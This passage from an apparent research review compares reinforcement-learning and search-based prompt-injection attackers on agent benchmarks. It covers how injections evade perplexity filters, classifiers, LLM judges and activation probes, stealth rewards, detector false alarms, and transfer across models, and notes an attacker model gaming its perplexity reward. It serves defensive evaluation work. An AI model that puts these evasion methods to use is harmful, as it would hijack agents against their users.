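### AutoInject against Meta-SecAlign-70B

Chen and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign-70B on 32 hard cases. They write that AgentDojo numbers its tasks from easy to difficult, so in each of its four environments they paired the two highest-numbered user tasks with the four highest-numbered injection goals. AutoInject's attack success rate was 21.88% (7 of 32), with a 95% interval of 11% to 39%. Five of the six templates never succeeded, and the other succeeded once.

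The result is good evidence that Meta-SecAlign-70B has weaknesses that template attacks miss, but the sample is too small for a precise estimate. Some of the data may also be missing. Chen and colleagues report 39.29% utility under attack for the model, which matches 11 of 28 cases but no whole number of cases out of 32.

Nasr and colleagues' search reached 96% on the same model, more than four times AutoInject's rate. The choice of cases probably explains more of this gap than the query budget does, since Nasr and colleagues didn't restrict themselves to the hardest tasks. Their search also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the injections and showed it the target's full replies, while AutoInject's much smaller model got feedback only on whether each attempt had worked and how a judge ranked it. A larger query budget can't explain most of the gap, because half of the search's successes took 37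 queries or fewer and AutoInject could use 260.

### AutoInject against evolutionary search

Chen and colleagues compared AutoInject with this kind of search. They had to write their own version of the search because Nasr and colleagues hadn't released their code. To isolate the effect of the algorithm, they gave both methods the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, the same judge and 260 queries per case.

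| Target | Cases | Evolutionary search | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 80 | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 80 | 40.0% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 144 (banking) | 13.9% | 36.57% |

The methods did equally well on the two small open models, but on GPT-5-nano, AutoInject succeeded more than twice as often. Training was probably the main reason, since AutoInject with frozen weights did not do much better than evolutionary search.

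This comparison fairly shows what each method can do with a small model, but it weakens the search considerably. The original search used a far more capable model, made about three times as many queries, and had access to the target's replies. It reached 75% against GPT-5-mini on Nasr and colleagues' 80 AgentDojo cases, where the template never worked. A small model seems to need training to attack a robust target, while a large one can do well by revising its attempts. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches with a strong attacker model and equal budgets.

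### What Nasr and colleagues attacked with reinforcement learning

*The Attacker Moves Second* reports breaking 12 defenses, most with success rates above 90%. Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they expected to work best against each defense. They report results from reinforcement learning for only four. The results for the other eight, including Meta-SecAlign, come from search and human testers.

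| Defense | What it is meant to stop | Result with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Prompt injection | Success in every case tested |
| Data Sentinel (a detector) | Prompt injection | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task, with the detector bypassed every time |
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| RPO (an optimized defensive prompt) | Jailbreaks | 98% |

StruQ is the only one of the four that fine-tunes a model against injection. It trains the model on examples that contain injected instructions, as does SecAlign, which some of StruQ's developers built later. The goal of the injections in this test was to make the model output a fixed phrase instead of doing the user's task. Most successful attacks imitated system-level instructions.

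The attacker's training made success easier to learn than RL-Hammer's did. In each session, the attacker had five rounds in which to send an injection, see the reply and a score, and try again, and the best score counted. Nasr and colleagues ran 32 sessions for each sample and used GRPO to update the attacker, a closed-source model without safety training.

For StruQ, the score was the target model's perplexity on the desired phrase, which falls as the phrase becomes more likely. Failed injections that came closer to working therefore scored better, which avoided the sparse reward that stalled plain GRPO against Meta-SecAlign. But computing perplexity requires the target's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The method would also be harder to apply to an agent, where success may depend on several tool calls in sequence.

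A score like this can also reward the wrong behavior. When Nasr and colleagues let the attacker choose both the injection and the target phrase, it learned to repeat one string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. This raised the score, but the attacker hadn't found any weakness in StruQ.

The StruQ result shows that a trained attacker can break a fine-tuned defense when the attacker has a detailed score and a simple goal. The result is weaker evidence about agents. Nasr and colleagues' appendix also gives a scoring rule for attacking Meta-SecAlign with reinforcement learning, but the 96% they report for that model comes from search.

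The search and human participants in a prize competition attacked the same 29 combinations of model, defense and AgentDojo task. The search succeeded on 69% of them. For each combination, at least one participant succeeded, and the best person to attempt all 29 succeeded on 75%. The group had an advantage, since hundreds of people could each try a different idea while the search ran once. The comparison didn't include a trained attacker, so it's still unclear whether one would find the attacks that skilled people find.

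### Why the success rates differ so much

Reported success rates against GPT-5-nano run from 11% to 95%, even when every attacker trained on GPT-5-nano itself.

| Attacker | Test | Training cases | Attempts per test case | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | InjecAgent | Other InjecAgent cases | 1 | 95% |
| RL-Hammer | InjecAgent | Other InjecAgent cases | 1 | 86% |
| PISmith | AgentDojo | Workspace tasks, AgentDyn coding tasks | 10 | 75% |
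| PISmith | AgentDojo | Workspace tasks, AgentDyn coding tasks | 1 | 52% |
| AutoInject | AgentDojo, banking only | The test case itself | Up to 260 | 37% |
| PISmith | AgentDojo | Workspace tasks | 1 | 24% |
| AutoInject | AgentDojo | The test case itself | Up to 260 | 11% |

Task difficulty has a large effect on attack success rates, both between benchmarks (InjecAgent is simpler than AgentDojo) and within AgentDojo. If AutoInject's banking results come from the same runs as its overall results, it succeeded in about 37% of banking cases and 7% of the rest against GPT-5-nano, and in about 98% and 39% against GPT-4.1-nano. Testing only banking will therefore produce much higher rates than running the whole benchmark.

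The number of attempts an attacker gets in a test also matters, and it should match the threat. Someone who can email an assistant dozens of times gets many tries, while someone who plants a single comment on a web page may get only one. If a paper reports only the best result of a long search, that result applies to an attacker who can keep trying and can tell when an attempt has worked.

Overlap between training and test cases also raises scores. PISmith's AgentDojo attacker was trained on workspace tasks, so more than half of its test cases may have been familiar. Its success rate more than doubled once training also covered AgentDyn's coding tasks, so the 24% partly reflected narrow training, and GPT-5-nano was less robust than it had seemed. On AgentDyn, the same attacker had an ASR@1 of 60%, though it had trained on part of that benchmark.

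*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains an attacker for each target and has it write eight injections for each of 100 training examples and 108 held-out ones. Separate results for the two sets would help show whether the attacker's success carries over to new examples. If its success rate is much lower on the held-out examples, it has probably learned something specific to the ones it trained on.

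Chen and colleagues reached Claude 3.5 Sonnet through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to models. Their requests also passed through an additional Amazon filter, so AutoInject's result applies to the model and the filter together. AutoInject succeeded in 12.59% of banking cases in this setup, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 26% of its AgentDojo cases against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The filter may account for some of the difference, along with the choice of tasks and the attackers themselves.

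These targets also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models aren't consistently harder to attack. RL-Hammer did worse against GPT-5 than against GPT-4o, but AutoInject did better against Gemini 2.5 Flash than against Gemini 2.0 Flash. RL-Hammer and PISmith both failed completely when trained directly against GPT-5.6-Luna with their original recipes.

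## Benchmark attacks on detectors and filters

When a detector flags a tool output, the software either drops that output or stops and asks a person. Small classifiers usually receive only the output's text, without the user's request. This makes attacks hard to detect, because "please send the March invoice to Anna" is an ordinary request from the user but an attack if it comes from a stranger's calendar entry. To hijack the agent, an attacker needs text that the detector classifies as ordinary content and the target follows as an instruction.

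### Why fluent injections pass a perplexity filter

A perplexity filter scores a text by how improbable each token is, given the tokens before it. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The filter flags any text whose perplexity is above a threshold.

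An attacker model starts out as an ordinary language model, so other language models usually assign its text a high probability. Wen and colleagues trained RL-Hammer without a fluency reward or a KL penalty, but its injections stayed readable. The perplexity filter flagged none of them, compared with 85% of GCG's. It also flagged none of the human-written bare goals or stock override phrases, so passing the filter doesn't require a trained attacker.

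Trained attackers don't always produce fluent text. The prompt for AutoInject's attacker contains examples of nonsense token sequences, and Chen and colleagues found that some of its learned suffixes were strings of unrelated words. A perplexity filter could still miss such suffixes if it averages over a long passage. For example, a passage might have 270 ordinary tokens with a typical probability of 1 in 10, followed by a 30-token suffix whose tokens each have a probability of 1 in 10,000. The suffix alone has a perplexity of 10,000, but the whole passage has a perplexity of only about 20, twice that of the ordinary text. A filter that scored short stretches separately would easily catch the suffix.

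### Evasion with and without a stealth reward

Wen and colleagues tested RL-Hammer against the perplexity filter, Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, ProtectAI's classifier, and GPT-4o-mini prompted to act as a judge. The table shows the share of injections each flagged.

| Attack | Perplexity filter | Prompt Guard 2 | ProtectAI | Judge | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare goal | 0% | 0% | 23% | 31% | 31% |
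| Override phrase | 0% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 46% |
| GCG | 85% | 80% | 100% | 99% | 32% |
| RL-Hammer | 0% | 16% | 17% | 85% | 100% |
| RL-Hammer with stealth reward | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97% |

The first four success rates match the earlier results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the target was probably that undefended model.

The attacker in the fourth row was rewarded only for success, so it had no reason to avoid detection, but the two classifiers still missed more than 80% of its injections. They caught nearly every override phrase, the kind of wording found in collections of known attacks, but flagged RL-Hammer's text about as rarely as the bare goal. However, RL-Hammer tends to settle on one pattern per run, so the detection rates of 16% and 17% may reflect a single polite pattern. An attacker that had settled on a commanding tone might have been caught more often.

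The judge was much better at spotting these injections, flagging 85% of them. Since every injection worked, only the other 15% would have both passed the judge and hijacked the target. Wen and colleagues then added a stealth reward based on the judge's verdict. The new attacker's injections passed the judge every time and succeeded 97% of the time.

The attacker trained against the judge, so the judge's 0% detection rate shows that an attacker can learn to beat that particular judge. A judge with a different model or prompt might still catch the attacks. The two classifiers, whose detection rates also fell to 0%, are a somewhat more independent test because they weren't part of the reward. But they had already missed most of the attacks, and the attacker in the second run may have settled on a pattern they didn't detect.

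A stealth reward would be harder to use against a robust target. If all eight injections in a group fail but the judge passes two of them, those two get an advantage of about +1.7 and the others −0.6. GRPO then teaches the attacker to write harmless text, just as RL-Hammer's formatting bonus taught it to write well-formatted failures. Rewarding only injections that both evade and succeed would avoid this, but fewer injections would earn a reward. If 10% of injections succeed and 15% independently evade the judge, only 1.5% do both. The share of groups of eight with mixed results then falls from 57% to 11%.

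### False alarms

Detection rates mean little without a false-positive rate, the share of harmless content that a detector flags, because a detector that flags everything catches every attack. Wen and colleagues give no false-positive rates, but Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured them for the same two classifiers. Liu ran the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's 97 user tasks without any injection or language model, which produced 339 harmless tool outputs. The last column of the table comes from a separate test with three of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, in which each detector's threshold was set so that it flagged 1% of harmless outputs.

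| Detector | RL-Hammer injections flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks with a false alarm | Fixed attacks caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 16% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 17% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | – | 31.9% | 53.6% | 9.5% |
| PIGuard | – | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% |

Prompt Guard 2 and ProtectAI's classifier caught about the same share of RL-Hammer's injections, but only Prompt Guard 2's flags are much evidence of an attack. ProtectAI's classifier flagged harmless tool outputs more often than attacks. The comparison is rough because Wen and colleagues appear to have scored the injections alone, while Liu scored complete tool outputs.

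The chance of a false alarm also grows with each tool output in a task. AgentDojo's tasks involve 3.5 tool outputs on average, so if each output had an independent 30% chance of setting off a false alarm, about 71% of tasks would have at least one, close to the 69% Liu measured. Many of these alarms are for text that contains no instruction. For example, PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a banking tool's message that a password had been updated.

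High scores on a public benchmark may reflect what the detector trained on. PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections on BIPIA, an older injection benchmark, at a 1% false-positive rate, but its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The training data also included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacker instructions, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed those instructions inside tool outputs, PIGuard did no better on the ones it had trained on (52.1%) than on the rest (55.8%). Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs that look like their training inputs. If so, a trained attacker has many ways to write injections that look different.

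### PISmith against seven defenses

Yin and colleagues tested PISmith against seven defenses for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has no injection defense of its own. The attacker's reward depended on the defended system's response, so an injection that a detector blocked counted as a failure. PISmith therefore learned to evade detectors without a separate stealth reward.

The Sandwich and Instructional defenses change only the prompt. Sandwich repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and Instructional adds a warning to ignore instructions inside that text. PromptArmor and DataFilter remove suspicious passages from the input before the target model reads it. PIGuard, PromptGuard (apparently the first version) and DataSentinel are detectors. DataSentinel was fine-tuned against simulated attempts to evade it.

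The table shows results averaged over the 13 text benchmarks, with utility measured without an attack. The template and the Strategy search are the same ones Yin and colleagues used against Meta-SecAlign-8B.

| Defense | Utility | Template | Strategy | PISmith, ASR@1 | PISmith, ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Sandwich | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
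| Instructional | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| PromptArmor | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| DataFilter | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| PIGuard | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| PromptGuard | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| DataSentinel | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

The template attack succeeded at most 25% of the time against the detectors and DataFilter, so a developer who tested only with templates would think these defenses worked fairly well. PISmith's attacks on PIGuard show one way around them. In an example from Yin and colleagues, the injection contains few commands and relies on a claim that a correct, up-to-date answer must contain the attacker's text.

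An attacker doesn't need training to break these defenses, though. Strategy beat PISmith's single attempt on four of the seven and tied it on PromptArmor, whereas PISmith had been far ahead against Meta-SecAlign-8B. With ten attempts, PISmith beat Strategy on all seven here too.

Two people checked 200 of the GPT-4o-mini judge's verdicts on whether attacks had succeeded and disagreed with four, so its mistakes probably don't change the overall results.

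### Does robustness have to cost utility?

None of the seven defenses combined high utility with a low attack success rate (ASR). Yin and colleagues take this as evidence of a fundamental tension between utility and robustness, since the defenses that preserve utility are easier to break and the more robust ones block harmless text as well as malicious text.

Across the seven defenses, utility and PISmith's ASR@1 rise together, with a correlation of about 0.85, but the correlation is only about 0.2 without DataFilter and DataSentinel. Sandwich and Instructional are also weak evidence of a tradeoff, because they kept utility high by doing little and barely reduced the success of even the template attack.

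PromptGuard reduced ASR less than random blocking would for the same loss of utility. A random filter that reduced utility from 0.74 to 0.66, as PromptGuard did, should also cut ASR by the same proportion, from 0.92 to about 0.82, but PromptGuard only cut it to 0.89. On MS MARCO, a question-answering benchmark, PromptGuard lowered utility from 0.97 to 0.51, yet 69% of attacks succeeded. PISmith's text may have made the detector rate some documents as safer than it did without an injection.

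DataSentinel did better than random blocking on average (0.52, compared with an expected 0.68), but its results differed sharply between short and long documents. On the four short question-answering and summarization benchmarks, it kept utility at 0.98 or higher, but PISmith still succeeded 77% to 91% of the time. On a task where the model must find a passage in a long document, utility fell from 1.00 to 0.08 and ASR was 0.02, apparently because the detector blocked nearly everything. This supports Yin and colleagues' explanation for long documents, but on short ones DataSentinel offered little protection. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack bypassed DataSentinel every time.

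DataFilter is the best evidence against a strict tradeoff between security and utility. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, it cut PISmith's ASR@1 from 0.98 to 0.67 while utility fell by only 0.01. On a news summarization benchmark, it cut ASR from 0.97 to 0.49 with no loss of utility. These attack success rates are still far too high for a product.

The results therefore support only the narrower claim that none of these seven defenses protected this small model well without losing utility. To measure the tradeoff within one detector, researchers would need to vary its threshold and train a new attacker at each setting. Some newer detectors may offer a better balance between protection and utility. Liu found that a 2026 detector from Horizon-Labs flagged none of the harmless AgentDojo outputs and caught 82% of the fixed attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. It would be a good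 detector to test against a trained attacker.

### A guardrail the researchers didn't choose

Filters can also affect experiments that aren't meant to test them. AutoInject had a success rate of only 12.59% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Chen and colleagues say is likely due to Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, the filter on the OpenRouter route. They have no run without the filter for comparison.

Claude's own attack success rate is 12.59% if the guardrail stopped no attacks that would otherwise have worked, and about 25% if it stopped half of them. The guardrail also affects training, because AutoInject gets the same failure signal whether the guardrail blocked a suffix or Claude ignored it, so it can't learn from blocked attacks that would have worked on Claude. Correcting the final rate therefore wouldn't show what AutoInject could have achieved against Claude alone.

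Some cases may also be missing. Chen and colleagues list 144 banking cases, but none of the four nonzero template rates for Claude matches a whole number of successes out of 144. The rates match fractions with smaller totals, such as 3 of 89 and 7 of 123. If requests that the guardrail rejected returned errors and were not counted, the published rates would cover only the requests that got through.

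Comparing attacks through the same service is more reliable. Random search reached 7.64% that way, so AutoInject did somewhat better against the combined system. But a guardrail that detects stock phrases will block templates more often than unusual suffixes, which makes templates look weaker against Claude than they are. Other commercial services could have similar filters that outsiders don't know about, so their success rates are best treated as results for the whole service.

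### Layers, query limits and retraining

Even an imperfect detector can be useful as one layer of defense because it stops some attacks that would have fooled the agent, and Yin and colleagues accept that filters can help in this way. But the layers' success rates can't simply be multiplied when the attacker trains against all of them together. The judge would have reduced RL-Hammer's success from 100% to 15% before training included the stealth reward, but it made no difference afterward.

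A defense that doesn't interpret the attacker's text may hold up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language-model attacker that revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while ordinary code that checked replies before the user saw them leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a check works well when the developer knows exactly what must not appear in the output. It is harder to write one for an agent that has to pay unfamiliar but legitimate accounts.

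Providers can also limit repeated queries. A full run of RL-Hammer sends about 99,000 injections to the defended target, so if a detector caught 1% of them, the provider would see nearly 1,000 alerts and could ban the account. Query limits are much less useful when the detector is public, because anyone can download Prompt Guard 2 or ProtectAI's classifier, train against it privately, and send only the finished attacks to the real service.

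Another defense is to retrain the detector on the attacks that evade it. *WARD* (2026) does this for a guard model that protects web agents. One loop searches for text that gets past the current guard, another updates the guard on the text that worked, and then the search repeats. If the search keeps finding the same pattern, the guard may learn only that pattern. *PIPETTE* identified the same problem in retraining agents.

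Testing the updated guard with a single fixed attack would reveal little. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) added text to web pages that told its guard model to report that the page was safe. Detection didn't drop and sometimes improved, apparently because such an obvious instruction was suspicious. An attacker trained against the guard would quickly learn to leave out such instructions.

### Detectors that read a model's internal state

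Some newer detectors use the target's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading. They usually apply a linear probe, which flags the text if a weighted sum of these numbers is high enough. An attacker can reword an injection to look harmless, but the injection still has to make the target follow its instruction, and a probe might detect that.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that standard probes flagged 41% to 80% of conversations that contained no injection, depending on the model. When they added matched harmless examples to the training data, including text formatted like an injection, false alarms fell to between 4% and 27% in applications the probes had seen in training. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the new probes caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent.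 A detector retrained on new attacks probably needs similar harmless examples, or it may learn to flag anything that resembles an attack.

Researchers have begun attacking these probes directly, though with search methods rather than reinforcement learning. *BASIS* (2026) uses GCG and a genetic algorithm to search for injections that both hijack the target and lower the probe's score. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), a probe on Qwen3-4B caught every plain injection at a 5% false-positive rate. The probe caught 47.5% after GCG optimized a suffix against it, and the model still followed the injections.

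The same suffix hardly affected an older ProtectAI classifier, which went from catching 62.5% of injections to 60%. Running a probe and a text classifier together might therefore stop an attacker who has prepared for only one of them. But the suffix wasn't optimized to evade both, and GCG needs access to the model's weights. Neither paper tested a reinforcement-learning attacker, which would need only to see whether each injection got past both detectors and worked.

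## Transfer to other models and tasks

Most of the attackers so far were tested on the same model they trained against. Outsiders often can't train against their target, because a company's private agent may not accept messages from strangers and a public service may ban an account that sends thousands of injections. These outsiders have to train against something else, plant the finished injection and hope it works on the target.

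How well an attack transfers depends on which conditions differ from training: the model, the user's task, the injection goal or the agent framework. The framework is the software that supplies the model's system prompt, tools and filters, and it can differ even when the model is the same. An attacker targeting a product built on GPT-4o can buy access to GPT-4o and train against it, so only the framework is unknown, while one targeting a company's in-house model knows neither the model nor the framework.

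Developers also care about transfer. They would not need to train a new attacker for every release if an existing one worked on new models and a low score from it reliably indicated that a model was safe.

### RL-Hammer's attackers on other models

Wen and colleagues tested each of their attackers on every model in their study, using the same 100 InjecAgent cases. The table shows attack success rates (ASR) in percent, with one row per attacker and one column per tested model. Every attacker trained on the undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and bold marks any other models it trained on.

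| Trained on | Meta-SecAlign-8B | Meta-SecAlign-70B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama only | 43 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | **98** | 99 | 41 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 36 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 70 | 94 | **98** | 7 | 1 | 56 | 0 | 38 |
| GPT-5-mini | 26 | 30 | 59 | 5 | **92** | 0 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
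| GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | 40 | 63 | 80 | 63 | **29** | **72** | 18 | 6 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 17 | 97 | 63 | 5 | 0 | **92** | 10 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 1 | 46 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 | **83** | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27 | 45 | 89 | 26 | 2 | 0 | 24 | 8 | **77** |

The attackers' success on other models depended heavily on the training target. The attacker trained on Llama alone succeeded at most 2% of the time on seven of the nine models. The one trained with Meta-SecAlign-8B reached 99% on Meta-SecAlign-70B but only 11% on GPT-4o. The one trained with GPT-4o reached 70% on Meta-SecAlign-70B and 56% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 1% on GPT-5.

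Success rates differ even more between target models. The seven attackers that trained on a defended model broke GPT-4o-mini in 41% to 97% of cases, though none had trained on it. GCG suffixes carried over from other models worked on it in only 3% of cases. Attackers that hadn't trained on GPT-5 broke it in at most 1% of cases.

Attackers trained on other models rarely succeeded against GPT-5, but an attacker trained on GPT-5 itself succeeded 72% of the time. A low success rate from a transferred attacker is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. However, an outsider with no way to query GPT-5 would have found the transferred attackers nearly useless.

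### Family, strength or luck

Wen and colleagues attribute the 99% result on Meta-SecAlign-70B to weaknesses shared by models in the same family. The next table lets us check this explanation on five pairs of closely related models. Its last column gives the average result for the other attackers that trained on a defended model but not on the one being tested.

| Trained on | Tested on | ASR | Average of other attackers |
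|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 99% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 94% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 0% | 0% |

A shared model family seems to help in three of the five pairs, but it isn't necessary. The Gemini attacker slightly outperformed the GPT-4o attacker on GPT-4o-mini, and the GPT-4o attacker slightly outperformed the Claude 3.5 attacker on Claude Sonnet 4.

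An attack that works on one model can also fail on another from the same family. The attacker trained on both GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini beat GPT-5 in 72% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 29%. RL-Hammer gives partial reward for each target beaten, so this attacker could earn most of its reward with a pattern that worked on Llama and GPT-5 but often failed on GPT-5-mini.

The tool format also changes with the model family in this setup. Wen and colleagues described the tools in the prompt for Llama and the Meta-SecAlign models, but used the built-in tool-calling feature of the commercial models. The format therefore stays the same when an attacker trained on Meta-SecAlign-8B is tested on the 70B version, but changes when it is tested on GPT-4o. Attackers trained on a commercial model were trained on both formats, since Llama was always one of their targets. This may partly explain why the GPT-4o attacker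 did well on Meta-SecAlign-70B while the Meta-SecAlign-8B attacker did badly on GPT-4o.

Another possible explanation is that attackers trained on stronger targets learn attacks that work on more models. To compare the rows fairly, we can average each attacker's results without the models it trained on, and without GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, since almost nothing transferred to them. The Llama-only attacker then averages 9%, and the others average between 17% and 45%, so training on a defended model helps. Among the defended models, though, stronger targets didn't reliably produce attackers that transferred better. The attacker trained on GPT-4o had the highest average (45%), just ahead of the one trained on GPT-5 (41%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini were both harder for RL-Hammer to break than GPT-4o, but attackers trained on them averaged only 17% and 19%.

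Luck could explain much of the rest. RL-Hammer tends to settle on a single pattern, and the random seed can change which one. Each row appears to come from one training run, so its results may depend more on the pattern that run found than on the model the attacker trained against. The GPT-4o attacker, for example, succeeded in 38% of cases on Claude Sonnet 4 and in none on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To settle this, Wen and colleagues would need to train several attackers per target and check whether their rows are similar, since testing the same attackers on more cases wouldn't show how much the training run matters.

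### Do attacks on strong models travel further?

Research on attacks written or refined without reinforcement learning gives more support to the idea that strength matters. In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the 44 attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that broke Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

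*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found a similar asymmetry. When an injection succeeded against GPT-5 on a task, it also succeeded against other models on that task 82.5% of the time on average. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) studied attacks hidden in scientific papers to raise the scores given by AI reviewers. Text refined against GPT-5 raised DeepSeek-Chat's scores by 2.72 points, while text refined against DeepSeek-Chat raised GPT-5's by only 0.15.

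Part of this asymmetry is trivial, because a model that is vulnerable to most attacks will also be vulnerable to most of those that beat GPT-5. Comparing attacks from different sources on similar models is more informative. In the competition, the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on the other vulnerable models, somewhat less often than the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5. But the 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 were the few that got through in a large contest, so they may just be unusually good.

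*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) studied attackers trained to jailbreak models over several messages. Attackers trained against models with stronger safety training transferred better, and an attacker trained against two model families together did best on a third, with an average success rate of 89.6%.

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin and colleagues trained an attacker against GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra in turn, then tested it on other models. Without further training, its ASR@10 was 47.3% on GPT-6-Luna, about the same as its 45.0% on GPT-5.6-Terra, the last model it had trained against. It also had some success on five other models it had never seen. Training against GPT-5.6-Terra also raised its ASR@10 on GPT-5.6-Luna, the previous target, from 87.5% to 93.8%.

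These results fit the idea that training against strong targets produces more general attacks, but this attacker also went through three full training runs, against three different models. An attacker given the same amount of training against three weaker models would be a fairer comparison. Even so, a developer could use such an attacker for a quick first test of a new model, because a high success rate would reveal a problem before any further training.

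### AutoInject and RL-Hammer from the same source model

Chen and colleagues trained AutoInject and RL-Hammer on GPT-5-nano and tested the attacks on other models. One test kept the attacker's banking goal fixed and varied the user's task across all 16 banking tasks. The other used eight new pairings of a user task and an injection goal, two from each AgentDojo environment. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR).

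| Tested on | Same goal, AutoInject | Same goal, RL-Hammer | New pairings, AutoInject | New pairings, RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 22.9% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9% | 4.2% | 20.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 2.1% | 15.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 0.0% | 55.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-nano (training target) | – | – | 10.0% | 25.0% |

With the goal fixed, AutoInject did about twice as well as RL-Hammer on GPT-4o-mini, and both methods mostly failed on the other three models. On the new pairings, AutoInject did better on every model except GPT-5-nano. RL-Hammer succeeded there on the two banking pairings, which resembled its training data, and failed on the other six.

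Chen and colleagues claim slightly more in their text than their tables support. They describe results on five models for the fixed goal, but the table has four because they dropped GPT-5-nano, where most of the test cases overlapped with RL-Hammer's training. For the new pairings, they claim a statistically significant lead on four models, but the table marks the lead as significant on all but Gemini 2.0 Flash.

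AutoInject's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 1.7% in the first test to 55.8% on the eight new pairings, even though attacks should transfer less well when the goal and the environment both change. Two of the new pairings use the same banking goal as the first test. If those two failed about as often as before, the other six must have succeeded about 74% of the time, so their goals were probably much easier to achieve on Gemini. The rates therefore depend heavily on which pairings Chen and colleagues happened to draw.

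AutoInject's average covers 15 runs, from five source pairings with three seeds each, and RL-Hammer's covers three runs, one per seed, but all of them are tested on the same eight pairings. The significance tests can therefore show that a difference would probably persist after retraining, but not that it would hold on other AgentDojo tasks.

AutoInject's template also contributed to its results. The fixed text in front of the suffix contains the injection goal and is nearly identical to one of AgentDojo's own attacks. That attack alone succeeds in about 24% of all AgentDojo cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 23% on GPT-4o-mini. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the template succeeds by itself on the eight pairings, so it's unclear how much of the 55.8% came from the trained suffix. The template could also explain why a suffix trained on banking tasks seemed to work in Slack and travel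 tasks, since the code inserts each new goal into the template.

The attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash was also easy to notice, because the agent completed the user's task in only 6.7% of runs, down from 50% without an attack. AutoInject's utility reward is meant to prevent this disruption, but its effect didn't carry over to the new model and tasks.

### A suffix that kept coming back

A Latinized spelling of "hallelujah", repeated among unrelated words, recurs across AutoInject's separate runs. Chen and colleagues count how many of AgentDojo's 949 pairings each of the five most common versions of this pattern broke. The most successful broke 70 on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 53 on GPT-4o-mini, but only two on GPT-5-nano. Another version, with mostly the same words in a different order, broke 55 on Gemini.

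Chen and colleagues suggest that the words may work because religious or formal language is associated with compliance in models' training text. They also suggest that the suffix may recur simply because it comes from the examples in the attacker's prompt. They had asked Claude to write some nonsense suffixes as examples and didn't optimize them further. Two of the five common versions end with a phrase about what a suffix could look like, which reads like a leftover from the prompt. Separate runs that start from the same model and examples can easily arrive at the same text, so the repetition is poor evidence that training found a shared weakness.

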